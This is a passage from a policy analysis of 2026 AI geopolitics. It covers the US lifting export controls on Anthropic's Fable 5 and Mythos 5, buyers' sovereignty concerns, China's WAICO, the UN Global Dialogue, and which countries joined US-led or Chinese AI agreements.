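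Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and was due to follow on other companies' clouds. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations, and Anthropic was working with the government to add more, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

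### Sovereignty or dependence?

Kratsios defines real AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology. During those 18 days, a foreign ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 could not use the model, which it had never owned. Owning a data center would not have helped, because the license requirement applied to the model in every foreign location. American customers lost access too, so the outage alone doesn't show that foreigners are worse off. But Commerce had set out to exclude foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not easily separate them from its foreign users.

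French President Emmanuel Macron warned at that week's G7 summit that nobody would buy these companies' models if "you can just flip the switch" overnight, DW reported. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said in Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the directive showed that the strategy behind the export program was no longer relevant to decision makers. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), a former acting commerce secretary compared the directive to the 2013 Snowden leaks, which exposed American surveillance of foreign communications. The Obama administration responded to the leaks with greater transparency and new safeguards, but European distrust lasted for years.

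A White House spokesman told Axios that the directive was part of balancing innovation and national security. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy suggested that it might be a one-off. The controls did end quickly, and the export program still drew dozens of applications by its deadline, the same day Lutnick lifted the controls. That suggests the controls did not deter sellers much. But buyers are the ones who risk losing a public service, and the important fact for them is that Washington has used this power against allies, even if it seldom does so again.

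The United States has a serious security case for keeping this power. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that large amounts of computing power can support models for cyberattacks, espionage and weapons development. Controls on shipments to China would achieve little if Chinese companies could rent the same chips in nearby countries. A government that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model after its release also needs some way to respond. Buyers cannot avoid export controls simply by switching to Chinese suppliers, since China has drafted its own.

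But the security case is stronger for some controls than for others. The remote-access rule targets particular countries and has a numerical threshold that a data center operator can plan around. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, gave customers no time to prepare and made no exception for a close ally. The need to act fast might justify the lack of notice, but it doesn't explain why an approved British hospital or security agency would be a greater risk than an American one.

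*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends confidential computing for sensitive work as one way to give buyers more control. It lets a government run or train a model on its data without exposing the data, even to the cloud provider. At least two American providers already offer it in data centers in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, at a premium that some governments can't afford. Confidential computing would address the fear that Americans might read a country's health records, but the provider could still withdraw the service, so a hospital that used Fable 5 this way would still have lost access to the model.

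Open-weight models offer more protection against a cutoff, because a new licence requirement cannot disable a copy that a government already runs on its own machines. The government might not get the next version, though. CNAS acknowledges that buyers would give up some performance and that open models weaken the developer's safeguards against misuse. The same protection against a cutoff worries security officials, because they cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded.

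Local ownership mainly protects the physical equipment. The owner can decide which ministries and companies get computing time, and no foreign data-center owner can shut them out. But under the remote-access rule, American conditions still apply to the chips after the sale, whoever holds them, so the owner controls them only within limits that Washington sets. Working through a local partner offers weaker protection. CNAS cites Honduras, where the California company MeetKai worked through the state telecom company, Hondutel. This can build local skills and political support, but it gives the country no control over the supply of chips or models.

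CNAS also argues that governments should think of sovereignty as continuity in a crisis rather than control over physical location. Its example is the UAE, where Iranian strikes took down two of Amazon's three regional data centers and local data rules limited the use of backups abroad. Foreign backups protect well against a missile or a fire but offer little protection against an export control, because another data center run by the same American company would be subject to the same order. CNAS wrote in April, before the directive, and conceded that fears of American "kill switches" might be overblown.

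None of these measures commits the US government to continued supply. A buyer would need a promise from the government itself, such as a notice period or a guarantee that existing services could continue while officials reviewed a new restriction. Kerry recommends a broader approach called "managed interdependence", in which countries accept that none can build the whole stack and cooperate with trusted partners on supply and safety reviews. This could work well for the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies make things that American AI companies cannot do without, but a country that only buys has much less to bargain with.

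## How China, the UN and other governments responded

A country that buys AI but doesn't build it has more bargaining power if it has a second supplier. China has offered to be that supplier, and since July 2025 it has been building an international organization around the offer. Meanwhile, UN members have held the first of the AI governance discussions that they agreed in 2024 to hold. Many governments have taken part in both the Chinese and UN efforts while also signing statements with Washington, so their signatures don't reliably indicate whose technology they will use.

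### China's alternative

In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump signed his order on AI exports, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization. China wanted it to support "open, inclusive and equitable" AI development, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China published an action plan on global AI governance the same day. Like the UN texts, the plan called for helping developing countries with infrastructure and skills.

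Li's proposal became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The 37 members then included Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, South Africa, Russia and Iran, but no G7 country.

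President Xi Jinping announced the new organization the day after the first signing. In a speech covered in Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Washington had justified both its chip controls and its June restrictions on two Anthropic models on security grounds, though Xi did not name the United States in these remarks.

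Eleven days earlier, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, had defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). The definition suits a supplier whose main rival uses export controls and asks partners to keep technology from China. But much like Kratsios's definition of sovereignty as "owning and using" the best technology, it does not cover the case where a government chooses a product freely and the supplier later withdraws it. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argued in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that sovereignty in China's sense means deferring to state control of information.

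### WAICO's money and mandate

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, its priorities are building skills in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of post-Soviet communications agencies, also lists harmonizing technical standards. A commentary on a Chinese state website, *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), expects WAICO to become "an active regulatory body", but none of these functions would let it regulate anyone.

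WAICO's work matching buyers with suppliers could matter more than its standards work. The Commerce Department does something similar with its menu of packages, and China is the largest supplier among WAICO's members. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called WAICO a pathway for moving developing countries onto China's AI stack. SESEC, however, left open whether members would adopt standards led by China.

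Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, a Central European think tank, wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work. She thought it mostly brought together work China was already doing with individual countries. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and would keep working to get the organization running. He said it had 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

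The firm commitments so far come from China itself. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years, or fewer than ten a year per country if spread evenly. He also promised AI application centers with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, and said China would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-based weather warning system. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* that weather and disaster agencies in more than 40 countries had already used MAZU online, so the promise may refer to a fuller version.

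China's economic planning agency published an eight-point plan for AI cooperation on the day Xi spoke. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) interprets it as a to-do list for WAICO, although the agency did not mention the organization. The 5,000 training places will not provide data centers, but other governments can check that number, and Washington gave no such figure for its financing programs in Delhi.

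### How open is China's offer?

China's best evidence of openness is its open-weight models, which Xinhua said had been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release many of their models this way, and a ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it if access is later cut off. Customers of Anthropic's two restricted models had no such protection in June 2026. Blablová thought China might look like the more predictable partner after the sudden changes in American policy.

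It is less clear whether Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models this way. Alicia García Herrero, an economist also writing for CEIAS, argued that companies cannot charge much for a model that anyone can run, and that competition among Chinese developers has squeezed their profits further. Schaefer argued that larger models cost more to train and therefore need more revenue. More capable open models are also riskier to release. Xi recommitted China to open source in July, which Schaefer took as a sign that Beijing was not ready to abandon it. Buyers also face a safety risk. Blablová pointed to studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones.

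A downloaded model also needs chips to run on, and China has few to spare. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes China's shortage of computing power as managed rather than a crisis. Chinese developers still want more high-end chips, and their engineers spend time adapting models to domestic ones. The commentary on the Chinese state website said China's initiatives would provide "hardware and training", but Xi's July pledges did not include general-purpose AI chips. A country that adopts a Chinese model may therefore still run it on American-designed chips and so depend on both China and the US.

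In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

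These exemptions protect much of what countries already use. For example, a Kenyan bank could keep running a published Chinese model, but it might not get the next version if that contained a listed technology. The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but not the deployment of restricted models overseas. A foreign ministry could therefore use a restricted model over the internet without a licence, but the developer might need one to install the model in the ministry's own data center, where the ministry would have more control over it.

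The proposal weakens Xi's complaint about national security, since Beijing also wants the power to withhold technology that others could misuse. The open-source exemption is still a difference in China's favor, because a customer who rents a closed American model cannot download it.

### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants included delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, White House adviser Katie Strickland, emphasized adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

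The organizers had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first. This gives some support to Kratsios's view that a focus on risk does not match what many countries need, but not to his case against the UN, since these governments were telling a UN forum what they wanted.

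In their summary of the meeting, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, stressed the importance of moving beyond access to AI toward the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, particularly in developing countries. They noted calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The Commerce Department's packages could supply some of these, but they could not give recipient countries a say in how American companies build their models.

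UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further in Geneva and called for guaranteed access for developing countries. That would address the fear of a sudden cutoff, but he cannot make Washington, Beijing or any company provide it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that in Shanghai eleven days later, he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. He did not treat it as a rival, and added that every country needed a seat at the table.

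The Geneva meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing efforts without creating a regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) acknowledges that such a dialogue could not bind the United States or China, but suggests it could help groups of countries pool computing power and expertise. One existing effort, Africa's AI factory initiative, develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies. That could help a hospital that earns no dollars, but the initiative still needs a supply of chips.

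Costa Rica suggested a more modest goal for 2027, basic compatibility between national rules. Governments would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents. Companies in small countries could then avoid repeating the same tests for every market. The Dialogue's current mandate allows only one more session, according to participants in a Brookings discussion, and the UN has scheduled it for New York in May 2027.

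### India, Europe and smaller states

India used its AI summit in February 2026 to shift attention toward adoption. The Delhi Declaration says that wide use of AI has "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development", which is close to Kratsios's argument. But India also wants to build on its own strengths by adding AI to its public digital systems and serving its 22 languages, without trying to make every layer of the stack, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). India joined Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on technology supply chains, during the week of the summit, according to Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026). India was not on SESEC's list of WAICO members in August.

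The European Union told the Geneva meeting that it was expanding its computing capacity to prepare for "a sovereign AI ecosystem". Its statement, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), also defends regulation on the grounds that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. This directly answers Kratsios's charge of "fear and overregulation", though the EU had just postponed some of its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months. EU officials supported the UN process and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU had joined Pax Silica less than two weeks earlier, so it evidently sees no conflict between working with Washington on supply chains and trying to depend on it less.

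Smaller countries have more reason to want a say in the rules because they are less likely to build the technology. Sierra Leone asked the Security Council for a global governance framework in September 2025. The prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia spoke at the Shanghai conference and, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, expressed confidence in WAICO. Cambodia had signed the agreement, but Thailand was not among the 37 members in August. Xinhua's paraphrase of the speeches is weak evidence of policy, and Thailand's lack of a signature is probably stronger evidence.

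### Counting support for the American offer

US officials can point to three agreements with broad support, and China can point to one.

| Agreement | Who joined | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | The United States joined 91 countries and international organizations | Voluntary cooperation on spreading the benefits of AI |
| Pax Silica, launched December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026 | A non-binding partnership on supply chains |
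| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | The United States and 34 others | Rules that favor innovation, joint research and possible joint exports |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 38 founding members by November | An intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai |

The Delhi Declaration has the most endorsements, but it is the weakest evidence of how governments view the American offer because China and the EU endorsed it too. It is more useful as evidence of what Washington will accept. The United States had refused to join the statement from the previous year's summit in Paris, and the Brookings article suggests that the US endorsement in Delhi may indicate openness to voluntary cooperation.

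Signing Pax Silica shows that a government supports working with the United States on chips and minerals, but not that it will buy American AI. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, including the EU, and treat Taiwan's endorsement as separate, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean also reports criticism that the group is unfocused and centered on the United States. To fund the group's work, the State Department invited applications in July for grants of $1 million to $50 million to build a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama. The system may help trade, but the grants would not pay for a poor country's data center.

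The June statement is the best measure of support for the American approach. Its signatories favor "pro-growth" regulation and want to expand access to computing power, but none promised to buy anything. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). The word "our" suggests that some of them hope to sell AI as well as buy it. Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE signed (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). The UAE brought G42 to the accompanying summit and presented itself as a "trusted global partner" (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, 2026).

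Countries can join both Pax Silica and WAICO, as Kazakhstan did. It joined Pax Silica in Washington in late June. Three weeks later its AI minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, where President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June, only Kazakhstan was on the WAICO list. India and the United Kingdom, which also belong to Pax Silica, were not on it.

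The two groups have few members in common, but their members could still combine American and Chinese technology. A Kazakh ministry, for example, could run a downloaded Chinese model on American chips if Washington allowed the chips to be shipped. The US remote-access rule concerns computing power for companies based in China and a few other countries, so it would not stop the ministry itself from using a Chinese model. China's draft controls would exempt the model if it were already public. However, the ministry could not buy the chips and the model together as one of the Commerce Department's packages, because those exclude Chinese models.

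Companies already mix suppliers in this way. The month after Germany joined Pax Silica, a BMW representative in Shanghai told Ma and Zhang that his company had adopted the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, and praised their cost efficiency. This is one employee's account to a Chinese state newspaper, but unlike a government's signature, it is evidence that a company uses the models.

The 10 billion downloads are also evidence of use, but they are hard to interpret. One company may download a model hundreds of times for testing, while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. The total does not show which countries the users are in, and it leaves out people who use Chinese models through an app. It also cannot be compared with a figure for closed American models, because customers do not download them. Comparing Chinese and American suppliers in Kazakhstan or Kenya would require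 knowing how much work ministries and companies there do with each country's models, and whose chips they run them on.
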